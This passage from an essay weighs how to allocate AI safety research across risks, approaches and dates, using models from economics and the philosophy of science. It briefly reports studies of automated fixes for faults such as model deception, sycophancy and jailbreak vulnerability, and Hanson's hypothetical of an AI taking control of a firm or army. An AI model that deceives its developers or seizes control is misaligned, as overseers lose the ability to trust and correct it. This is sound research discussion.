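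The two models therefore differ over the first unit of effort, for which there is very little evidence. Cotton-Barratt's derivation doesn't show that a small team is worthwhile, because in his model effort below the lower end of the range achieves nothing. A slight change to the curve reverses the result. If marginal value falls as 1/(*x* + 10), where *x* is the number of researchers, it is almost the same as before for large teams but no longer infinite when *x* is zero. The 1,000 researchers then divide into 917, 83 and 0.

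### How much tractability can vary

The three risks in the example are equally tractable, but real ones may not be. A forum post from May 2022, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that the differences are limited. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved each time effort doubles. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, for the same 10% chance. Most problems that people can solve at all seem easier than that. One doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and important problems that easy are rare. Most problems therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling.

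Cotton-Barratt's formula supports the conclusion. Raising the maximum effort a problem might take from a hundred to a million times the effort so far makes the problem only three times less tractable.

A hundredfold range in tractability is just wide enough to offset the difference between a 10% risk and a 0.1% risk. To justify equal numbers of researchers on both, a person would have to believe that doubling the effort on each would remove all of the smaller risk but only 1% of the larger one.

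The argument assumes that returns are logarithmic, that the problem can be solved, and that there is some plan of attack. It gives teleportation as an example of a problem with no such plan. Tractability also depends on where the boundaries of the problem are drawn. One commenter imagines an AI safety researcher who will finish one small part of the problem tomorrow and the whole problem in twenty years. Today's work counts towards both, yet the part is vastly more tractable. Another commenter doubts that the range covers very neglected problems, having looked for ways to fund adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisation to give the money to. Someone trying to fund work on an AI risk with no researchers could have the same difficulty.

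### Thresholds, small teams and work that can't be split

Logarithmic returns are a reasonable assumption when we know little about a problem, but learning more about it can be a reason to drop that assumption. A commenter on the post about the hundredfold range gives the Covid vaccine as an example. Doubling total spending from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of solving the problem, because neither sum could pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people, whereas doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion did have an appreciable chance. Early money can still help by attracting later money, but far more than $2 million was coming for the vaccine anyway.

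Cotton-Barratt gives two similar cases. In one, a project combines a puzzle of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of routine work, so completing it takes at least 1,000 units of effort. In the other, people already know a slow method that takes 100,000 units, so the only uncertainty is whether a faster one exists.

Returns can also be *S-shaped*, so that each new member adds more than the last until the team is large enough, and less after that. Suppose work on the 0.1% risk needs at least twenty people, perhaps because it combines several specialisms. The proportional rule assigns nine, which is too few to achieve anything. The funder should compare twenty with none, and may do best to choose none. Other work has almost no diminishing returns. Hauling away a pile of rubbish takes about the same effort per load throughout, so everyone should work on the pile most worth clearing until it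 is gone.

Some experiments can't be designed until earlier ones have results, so a second team can't run them at the same time. Experiments on AI models also require computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) distinguishes between research in which people can readily substitute for computing power and research in which the two are complements. If they are complements, hiring researchers without buying more computing power soon adds little.

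### Bad ideas and hard problems

When an attempt fails, the idea may have been bad or the problem may be hard. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Nicholas Wu (2026) works out what a researcher should do when they can't tell which. The researcher in his model has a fixed amount of effort to spend at each moment and can give up some of the payoff to think of a new approach. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and only a valid one produces a breakthrough. The breakthrough comes at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy.

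A solver who knows how hard the problem is should give each approach the same amount of effort and then drop it for good, but one who doesn't know should sometimes return to an earlier approach. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and breakthroughs come twice as fast if it is easy. The unit of time is the average wait for a breakthrough from a valid approach when the problem is hard. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, divides effort between both until 2.25, and then starts a third.

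Wu's formulas show why. When the solver leaves the first approach, the chance that it is valid has fallen to about 41%. When the second approach also fails, the problem is more likely to be hard, so the first failure is weaker evidence that the first approach is invalid. The chance that it is valid rises to about 43%. A new approach also becomes less attractive, because it too would probably be slow.

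The solver never stops looking for new approaches if the hard version of the problem is slow but possible to solve, though it eventually stops if that version is impossible. A long run of failures in AI safety is therefore a weaker reason to abandon the field, or its old ideas, than it might seem.

Wu's model implies a limit on what more researchers can do, though it has only one solver and so doesn't give the right number of them. Suppose a field has ten independent approaches, each with a 5% chance of being valid. The chance that at least one is valid is 40%, and adding people to those ten can't raise it. Ten more approaches like them would raise it to 64%. One more researcher can therefore add much more by trying a new approach than by joining an existing one. Wu also finds that an entrepreneur who bears the cost of new ideas but shares the reward with an investor tries too few of them.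 Researchers who depend on grants may face a similar incentive.

### What has happened to research productivity

By the 2010s, doubling the density of transistors about every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The 2017 working paper estimates that research effort across the American economy had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while economic growth per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, with a similar decline for cancer and heart disease.

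This pattern fits logarithmic returns if an idea is something that raises output by a fixed percentage. Steady growth then means that ideas arrive at a steady rate even though research effort keeps multiplying. But the number of transistors on a chip grew much faster than the number of researchers, so by that measure each researcher achieved more than before. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, questions using percentage growth as the benchmark. For AI safety, the natural measure would be the share of the remaining risk that a researcher removes, which nobody has measured.

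Bloom and colleagues calculated the 23-fold increase by dividing research spending by scientists' wages, not by counting researchers, so money for equipment counts as people, as the OECD explains. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that other researchers dispute the decline. Some argue that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce or that the measurements are flawed, though these arguments have critics too.

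Scannell writes for the OECD that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. In Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, he describes the rate as roughly flat since then. If returns were logarithmic, approvals per dollar should have kept falling as total spending rose. However, the newer drugs tend to treat rarer diseases, so the number of patients helped may have fallen even though the number of approvals held steady.

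The size of a field may also affect what its members work on. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites studies finding that progress slows in large fields, and that small teams tend to open new directions while large teams develop existing ideas. A funder with money for a hundred researchers might therefore do better to support twenty teams of five than one large institute, at least while the field lacks good ideas.

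Researchers can run into diminishing returns because they duplicate one another's work or because their predecessors have already made the easy discoveries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the economists' term "stepping on toes" for the duplication. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes both effects in an equation for technological progress:

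growth rate = α × *R*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4),

where *R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68% at first, because of duplication. The last term slows progress further as technology advances.

If the loss of easy discoveries were the only cause of diminishing returns, 1,000 people working for one year would achieve as much as 100 people working for ten. With the exponent of 0.75, the smaller group puts in about 1.8 times as much effective effort for the same number of researcher-years, but it has to start early enough to work for ten years.

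## Working early or waiting: models of timing

A small group that starts early duplicates less work than a large group that starts late, but it has to choose its problems with less information. Economists have long studied such choices, mostly for forests, factories and pollution. *Option value* is the value of keeping or creating a choice that can be made later with better knowledge. A funder can keep choices open by saving money, which can still go to any project, or create them by training researchers, since nobody can hire a thousand experienced safety researchers at short notice unless they have already been trained.

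### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for irreversible damage to nature. A government that preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but it can't undo the clearing. The benefit of delaying such a decision comes entirely from what people learn in the meantime, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains.

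Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building the factory today is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so being able to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the benefit of knowing the new price.

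Money and years spent on research can't be recovered, as with the factory, which is a reason to wait, but a catastrophe is irreversible too, which is a reason to hurry. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which the two reasons nearly balance. A policy against pollution costs $2 billion and prevents $2.5 billion of expected damage. If the government waits ten years, it will learn whether each ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year. Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion in policy costs and adds an expected $1.24 billion of damage, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the added damage rises to $1.49 billion and the government should act now.

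In this model, uncertainty is a reason to wait, although people often cite it as a reason for urgent action. Suppose the damage will turn out to be $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30. The average stays the same, but the advantage of waiting grows from $0.09 billion to $0.51 billion because the government might avoid a useless policy. But the model assumes that the government can still act after ten years, which it couldn't do after an extinction.

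### A funder with a hundred researchers

Suppose a funder can pay 100 researchers for ten years, starting either now or a decade from now. Dangerous AI will have one of two equally likely designs, and everybody will know which by the start of the second decade. Each researcher lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points if they work on the right design, and not at all if they work on the wrong one.

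The funder could also pay ten people to teach during the first decade. Each would produce five qualified researchers, and the funder would have enough money left to employ 90 researchers in the second decade.

| Plan | Risk removed if 100 qualified people are available later | Risk removed if only 40 are available without training |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 do research now | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
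| All the money waits | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Ten teach now, 90 do research later | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

Waiting doubles the value of the money if researchers will be plentiful, but it is the worst plan if they will be scarce. Funding teachers gives up little in the first case and more than doubles the result in the second, and the teachers don't need to know which AI design will be dangerous.

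The danger might also arrive during the first decade, before the later research starts. Starting research now is better than waiting with plentiful researchers only if the chance of this is above 50%, and better than teaching if it is above about 44%.

Pindyck notes that many of a firm's opportunities to invest come from knowledge, reputation and other resources it has built up over time. In Kulatilaka and Perotti's *Strategic Growth Options*, an early investment makes a firm better able to use later opportunities, so greater uncertainty can encourage it to invest early. *Strategic Growth Options in Network Industries* (Lin and Kulatilaka, 2007) also finds that this benefit of investing early often outweighs the benefit of waiting when uncertainty is high. The firms in these models gain partly by deterring competitors or by getting users to adopt their standard. Safety researchers have less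 to gain in these ways, so the results apply to them only in part.

### Which work to do first

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord examined how the value of different kinds of work changes over time. He uses the term *nearsightedness* for the difficulty of seeing far in advance which work will matter. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that another danger was greater or that policy work would have achieved more. Mainstream AI researchers might also have solved the problem without her. Her ten years of work would be worth more later, when she could better judge what to work on.

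Three of Ord's four reasons to do some work early are *course-setting*, *self-improvement* and *growth*. Course-setting means finding out whether a field is working on the wrong things and redirecting it, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means lasting gains in skill, efficiency or influence. People go to university at the start of their careers so that they have longer to use what they learn. Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. Invested money might double in two or three decades, while a movement can grow by more than 10% a year until it runs out of people who are easy to recruit.

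Ord's last reason is *serial depth*, the number of steps that must be done one after another, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. He was least certain about this one. The business examples he knew suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, so serial depth is a weak reason to begin decades early.

When Ord wrote, a survey of 174 experts gave 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and leading AI researchers gave 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, he thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or course-setting might be worth ten times as much. If later research is the baseline for both guesses, an hour of early recruiting would be worth a hundred hours of early research. Ord therefore recommended putting more effort into course-setting, self-improvement and growth over the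 next decade, and more into research on specific risks after that.

Neither figure comes from data. In the example of the hundred researchers, early research is worth half as much as later research because there are two possible designs. With ten possible designs, it would be worth a tenth as much. If researchers were plentiful, starting now would then beat waiting only if the chance of the danger arriving in the first decade were above 90%.

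The figure for growth depends on how large the field would have become without early recruiting. If it would have reached the same size a few years later anyway, early recruiting brings some work forward and adds nothing after that. Ord acknowledges that fast growth can also harm a movement by changing its values or making it more likely to collapse.

Ord makes exceptions for early research that tests whether a risk is credible, gives the subject academic standing, or keeps a movement from becoming too abstract to attract people. He counts these benefits as course-setting or growth. That is reasonable, but it makes his advice harder to apply, since people could claim one of these benefits for nearly any early project. When the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again twelve years later, its curator asked readers whether the movement had divided its resources correctly.

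### Hanson's case for waiting, and the replies

Robin Hanson thinks people should deal with most problems when they appear, and that starting much earlier requires a special reason. He expects people to have both more knowledge and more money later. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that money invested now "gives us far more money to spend on analysis later".

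This argument applies better to funders than to researchers, because a researcher can't save a year of working time and use it in 2040. Even a funder's savings are of little use if there are too few qualified people to hire. Some of what people will know later also depends on research done now. Hanson could reply that ordinary AI development will supply most of that knowledge. That is plausible for knowledge of how the systems work, but less so for knowledge of how they might deceive their developers.

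Hanson also thinks useful safety work needs a concrete design. He told AI Impacts that engineers check a nuclear plant by working through every strut that could break and every pipe that could burst. They study many accidents that will never happen, but they need a detailed design of the plant to do it.

Hanson's interviewers suggested that advanced AI might resemble the neural networks of 2019, in which case researchers could already work on methods for understanding such systems. Hanson did not object to this work if the assumption was right, but he doubted that those techniques would produce broad human-level AI within twenty years, and expected it to take at least a century. Researchers in 2026 can experiment on highly capable systems, so his objection no longer applies to most experimental safety work, though it still applies to abstract work from the 2000s on machines nobody knew how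 to build.

When the interviewers also raised field-building, Hanson asked them to imagine telling people in the year 1000 to build up a field that would study nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that a field is useful only if people build it shortly before they need it, and that starting ten times too early is "crazy". But the analogy assumes that everyone knows the need is far away. In the year 1000, the chance that people would need a field on nuclear war within 15 years was practically zero. Suppose instead that a field takes 15 years to build and there is a 10% chance that people will need it within that time. If they wait until the danger is obvious, the field will not be ready in that 10% of cases.

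Hanson thinks the case for working early depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. If AI could arrive all at once in any year, with an average wait of two centuries, it would have a 0.5% chance of arriving next year, and he accepts that this might justify acting early. If progress consists of many small steps, people who are only halfway there can tell that the rest will take more than five years. He thinks the history of innovation supports small steps. In 2022 he asked why people who rejected Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden AI takeover still considered early safety work a priority.

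One answer is that gradual progress gives people warning but may not give them enough time. Some research has to happen in sequence, and companies may depend heavily on the systems before anyone has made them safe. Hanson expects ordinary incentives to deal with this. For example, a taxi firm would notice and replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars to passengers. He compares an AI that takes control of a firm or an army with a human coup, and thinks liability insurance can cover harm to outsiders when an owner loses control of a car or plane. These arguments work for losses that a society can survive, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of its customers.

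Early alarm might also make people ignore later warnings. Hanson says enthusiasts have claimed for fifty years that it is time to colonise space, so the public may not believe them when it is. AI has had similar cycles of excitement and fear. He thinks a hundred cautious experts could keep their credibility more easily without a hundred thousand fans repeating a stronger version of their message.

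The danger Hanson describes comes from public alarm, and a funder can pay for research without causing any. Hanson says that warning people a pipe could break is different from telling them it will break soon. If an expert says a risk has a 1% chance and nothing happens, the expert has not made a false prediction. Still, the public may remember the warning but not the probability. Hanson acknowledges that the fans have also helped bring in money and attention.

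Even so, he thinks the right number of people is "not zero at any time". Somebody has to keep asking whether the time has come, and they can't answer well without working on the subject. He suggests that a dozen people might be enough, or perhaps 10 to 100. They could also set up a system to track progress in AI and tell everyone else when to start.

### How fast to spend the money

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates a spending schedule for a funder who wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, to turn out well. In the model, one funder controls all the money and can save it or spend it on research or influence. Spending on research adds to a stock that includes knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Spending on influence adds to a second stock, the funder's control over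 how others develop AI.

With their preferred inputs, the stock of research changes each year by

(research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × (existing research).

Doubling research spending adds only 23% more new research, and 3% of existing research loses its relevance every year. Influence has steeper diminishing returns and loses half its value in under three years. Competition from other groups also raises its price, eventually to fifty times the 2015 level.

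Research and influence together make up the funder's preparedness, *S*. If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well is

1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))),

where *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and *l* sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped, so extra preparedness helps most in the middle. The program weights the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives then, discounts later years, and searches for the schedule with the highest total.

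The table gives the approximate share of the funder's capital that the best schedule spends each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Difficulty of success | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

If the problem is hard and AGI is far away, the funder should save, because only a much larger total can reach the steep part of the curve. If the problem is hard and AGI is close, there is no time to save. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. In the medium case with AGI around 2040, the best schedule increases the discounted chance of success by about 15% relative to spending a steady 4% a year. In the hard case with AGI around 2050, the increase is less than 2%.

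Cook chose the roughly forty inputs behind these results, and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more". When he drew most of the inputs at random from plausible ranges, the best fixed spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. The case for spending more than 3% seems fairly robust within the model, but the case for 35% depends on a particular view of the date and difficulty.

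A second version of the model is closer to Ord's advice. In this version, the funder has a stock of people, skills and trust that grows by itself, and can use it up on direct work that quickly goes out of date. If AGI is likely around 2040 or 2050, the funder should use no more than about 3% of this stock a year at first, and use most of it close to when AGI arrives.

The main model also supports Hanson's idea of keeping watch. If funders learn six months ahead that AGI is coming, and can spend a tenth of their money in that time, the model's measure of success rises by 36%. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, it rises by 56%. Perhaps surprisingly, the possibility of a warning raises the best spending rate for the period before the warning.

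Several of the inputs are now out of date. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion as available to the effective altruism community for all causes, but $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. They assumed the money was growing by 20% a year, but without his fortune the same figures imply only about 6% or 7%. Slower growth and a smaller starting sum both lower the best spending rate, though in their tests with slower growth the best rate was still higher than what funders were spending.

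Cook and Corlouer take their median date of 2040 from forecasts made in October 2022, and progress since then has made it look late to many people. An earlier date raises the best rate, so the two corrections have opposite effects. The model also leaves out safety research that other people pay for, which they consider its biggest weakness. If AI companies will do most of the work anyway, the funder's timing matters much less.

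### When AI can do the research

Cook and Corlouer also assumed that progress in AI doesn't affect the cost of safety research unless optional settings are turned on. If AI can do a researcher's work cheaply in ten years, that is another reason to wait. For example, if one person with AI assistance can then do as much as ten people do now, a project that needs ten years of a researcher's time today will need one year.

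*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this kind of automation on ten known faults of language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour on one chip. They then used scores on public benchmarks to improve the method.

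The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. The experiment doesn't show how the agents would compare with a team that had months to develop a training method.

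Work on these faults was suitable for automation because people could already measure them. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though benchmarks can measure many common failures. Chen and colleagues set aside problems such as how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors. On such a problem, an automated researcher could make a dangerous mistake that nobody notices.

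In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes experiments, conceptual research and direct work on making particular systems safer. He thinks experiments are the most obvious fit for current AI. Conceptual research includes working out what researchers should aim for and how to measure it. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment didn't have to do this, because they started with benchmarks that people had already made.

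Automation therefore most reduces the value of early work that involves running experiments or adjusting a known training method to improve a benchmark score. If agents can soon find a fix in a day, a person who spends a year finding it now only makes it available sooner. Early direct work on a particular model also loses value when its developers replace the model.

Benchmarks and clear descriptions of faults keep more of their value, because agents need them before they can start. So does the conceptual work behind them, if it turns out to describe the systems people build. Training people only to run experiments looks less useful than it did when Ord wrote, but training people to choose good questions and notice bad work may be more useful, since each could direct many agents. That judgement can take years to acquire, and the first AI able to do the hardest safety research may also be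 the first that people can't safely trust to do it unsupervised.

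## Spreading researchers over several risks, approaches and dates

Suppose again that a funder has 100 researchers and that two designs for dangerous AI are equally likely. If all 100 study the same design, they remove one percentage point of risk half the time and nothing the other half. If 50 study each design, they remove half a point either way. Both plans remove half a point on average, so dividing the researchers makes the result more certain but no larger. Investors spread their money because they dislike large losses more than they like equally large gains, but a funder who wants to save as many lives as possible in expectation doesn't have that reason to spread researchers.

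Dividing the researchers raises the average if returns diminish. Suppose the first 50 people on the right design remove 0.7 points, and the next 50 add only 0.3. The divided group then removes 0.7 points whichever design is right, while the concentrated group averages 0.5. The proportional rule for dividing researchers among risks depends entirely on diminishing returns.

Another reason applies when researchers are trying different ways to solve the same problem. A second solution adds little, so the funder mainly wants at least one attempt to work.

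### Approaches that fail together

The ten approaches in the earlier example, each with a 5% chance of success, have a 40% chance of at least one success only because they are independent. If they all succeed or all fail together, the chance is only 5%, and nine of them are redundant. Most real cases probably lie in between. For example, several AI safety methods might all depend on people being able to tell whether a system's answers are good. In every row of this table, each approach has a 5% chance on its own.

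| What the ten approaches have in common | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| An assumption that is 50% likely to be true (if it is, each approach has a 10% chance) | 33% |
| An assumption that is 10% likely to be true (if it is, each approach has a 50% chance) | 10% |
| Everything | 5% |

In the third case, an eleventh approach that depends on the same assumption adds about 0.005 percentage points. An approach that doesn't depend on it adds 0.9 points, even with only a 1% chance of working. A funder who ranked proposals by their separate chances of success would choose the one that adds less.

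*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares how several alignment techniques could fail, and recommends that future research favour techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of the leading ones. The comparison is exploratory and covers only a sample of techniques. Nobody has measured these correlations well enough to say which row of the table describes AI safety.

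### Trying several approaches at once

The economist Richard Nelson worked on a similar problem at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended running competing projects when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system.

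*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through an example from Nelson's 1961 article. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and shows whether the design is good or poor. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case developing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then develop the best.

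| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month is worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because it lowers the chance of having to develop a poor design from 60% to 36%. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

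Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. If the Air Force stops as soon as it finds a good design, and accepts the third design whatever its quality, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. This is the better plan if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars. It is better still if the Air Force can use what it learns from each prototype to build the next. But research groups can also learn from one another while working at the same time, which is a reason to run them in parallel.

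In AI safety, how much harm a delay does depends on when the danger arrives. A field can try a few ideas, learn why they failed and move on if the danger is forty years away, but it doesn't have time to make many attempts one after another if the danger may be five years away.

The atomic bomb project was urgent, and American authorities initially supported five ways of producing the material for the bomb. They expected each to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. According to Scherer, the order in which the five methods appeared most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favourites in late 1941, but it proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant a year later. A programme that had chosen only one method in 1941 could easily have chosen the centrifuge.

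### When everyone chooses the likeliest approach

The Air Force could order its contractors to try different designs, but scientists mostly choose their own work. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) shows how sensible individual choices can divide that work badly. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or guess it by building models. They all use X-rays because everyone agrees that X-rays are likelier to work. Only the models would have worked, so the chemists still haven't found the structure.

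Kitcher's simplest formula gives a method's chance of success with *n* workers as

*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the chance it would have with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. For simplicity he assumes that at most one of the two methods can succeed, so their chances add up. Suppose *p* is 50% for X-rays and 30% for models, *k* is 0.05, and there are 100 chemists. With everyone on X-rays, the chance of success is 50%. The best division is 55 on X-rays and 45 on models, with a 74% chance.

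If there were only ten chemists, all ten should use X-rays, because the first person to try models would add slightly less than the tenth person using X-rays. A very small field may therefore do best to concentrate on its best idea at first and spread out as it grows.

Selfish chemists would do better than the high-minded ones in the story. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. A chemist using a crowded method then has a reason to switch to the less crowded one. With the same numbers, chemists stop switching when 66 are using X-rays and 34 are building models. The chance of success is then 73%, nearly the best possible.

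This fails if a method needs many workers before it achieves anything. Under Kitcher's second formula, if a method needs 40 people to reach its full potential, one chemist who switches to models would have about a 0.06% chance of the prize, compared with 0.5% for staying, so nobody switches. If a laboratory of twenty switched together, each member would have a 0.75% chance, which is why Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors can be useful. For AI safety, this is an argument for funding whole teams to start neglected approaches.

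These results may depend heavily on the details of the models. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of Michael Weisberg's research, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's model and a later model by Michael Strevens changes their behaviour qualitatively. Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon conclude that the models don't show that prizes for being first lead to the best division of labour. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that institutions affect where scientists work, and that moving trained people from one method to another is difficult in practice.

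Researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe would not need prizes to avoid the problem if each asked where one more person would help most. They would need to know what everyone else was working on, and some would have to spend years on ideas they thought were probably wrong. Kitcher's historical example is Alexander du Toit, one of a few geologists who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical calculations seemed to rule it out.

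### When the people deciding disagree

Kitcher's calculations assume that everyone has the same goal and agrees about each method's prospects. Suppose instead that two donors jointly fund 1,000 researchers for ten years. One thinks risk A is 10% likely and risk B 0.1% likely, and the other thinks the reverse. With logarithmic returns and the same range of difficulty as before, each donor would want about 990 people on the risk they consider larger and would expect that to reduce risk by 7.5 percentage points.

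An even division of the researchers removes 6.8 points by either donor's estimates. If the donors tossed a coin for control of the whole group, each would expect the group to remove only 5.0 points. Both gain from the even division because each additional researcher achieves less than the one before. If every researcher achieved the same amount, the coin toss and the even division would be equally good in expectation.

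If the donors disagree about the evidence, and neither has a good reason to trust their own judgement over the other's, they can average their estimates. Both risks then have a 5% chance, and an even division is the best plan by their shared estimate. If they disagree about values, such as how much future generations count, averaging wouldn't bring either of them closer to the facts, but an even division is a compromise that both can accept.

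### Why several catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

We have so far assumed a fixed number of researchers, but a government can also increase its spending. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it should fund every project whose benefit exceeds its cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this rule can fail for very large projects.

In one of their examples, two future catastrophes will each halve consumption unless society prevents them. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent either one, but only 60% to prevent both. Each costs 35% to prevent, so each project is worthwhile when judged on its own. But once society has paid for one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, which is less than its cost, so society should prevent exactly one.

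Starting with the best project and then adding others doesn't always work either. In another example, preventing the first catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, while preventing each of two others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first. Preventing all three would be better than preventing only the first, but the best plan is to prevent the second and third and accept the first.

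Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven real dangers, including pandemics, climate change and nuclear terrorism, but not AI. Under one plausible attitude to risk, society should prevent all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. Under a more cautious attitude, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They call their figures rough.

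In Martin and Pindyck's model, a second danger also makes preventing the first more valuable. Society would pay 33% of its consumption to prevent a catastrophe that was the only threat, and 40% if another threat remained. People in their two-catastrophe example survive the second catastrophe but are poorer, so any further loss hurts them more. Thorstad found the opposite for extinction, because later dangers shorten the future that today's work protects.

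This interaction is negligible for a small research budget. Two thousand researchers at $500,000 each cost about 0.003% of American GDP, and Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary rule for projects that are small and not too numerous. The interaction would matter for a budget as large as the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline case. A government couldn't sensibly adopt that budget without considering its planned spending on pandemics and nuclear war.

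### AI that comes early and AI that comes late

Researchers can also divide their work among the dates when advanced AI might arrive. Suppose it has a 25% chance of arriving early and a 75% chance of arriving late, the two cases need different research, and returns are logarithmic. If there will only be 1,000 researcher-years of work in total, 250 should go to the early case and 750 to the late one. But people who join the field later can still work on the late case. If they will supply another 9,000 researcher-years, all of the first 1,000 should go to the early case, even though it is only a third as likely.

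Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this reasoning to compare roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years with its arrival in 20 to 70 years. His first model multiplies three ratios: how likely the early case is compared with the late one, how relevant present work is to each, given our nearsightedness about the future, and how much more work the late case will eventually receive.

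Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute provided the inputs. Eight of them estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion. Each of the other ratios had five estimates, made without discussion.

| Input | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the early case ÷ the late case | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work to the early case ÷ the late case | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
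| Total work on the late case ÷ the early case | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done on the late case ÷ the early case | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so direct work on the early case is about three times as valuable even though it is much less likely to matter.

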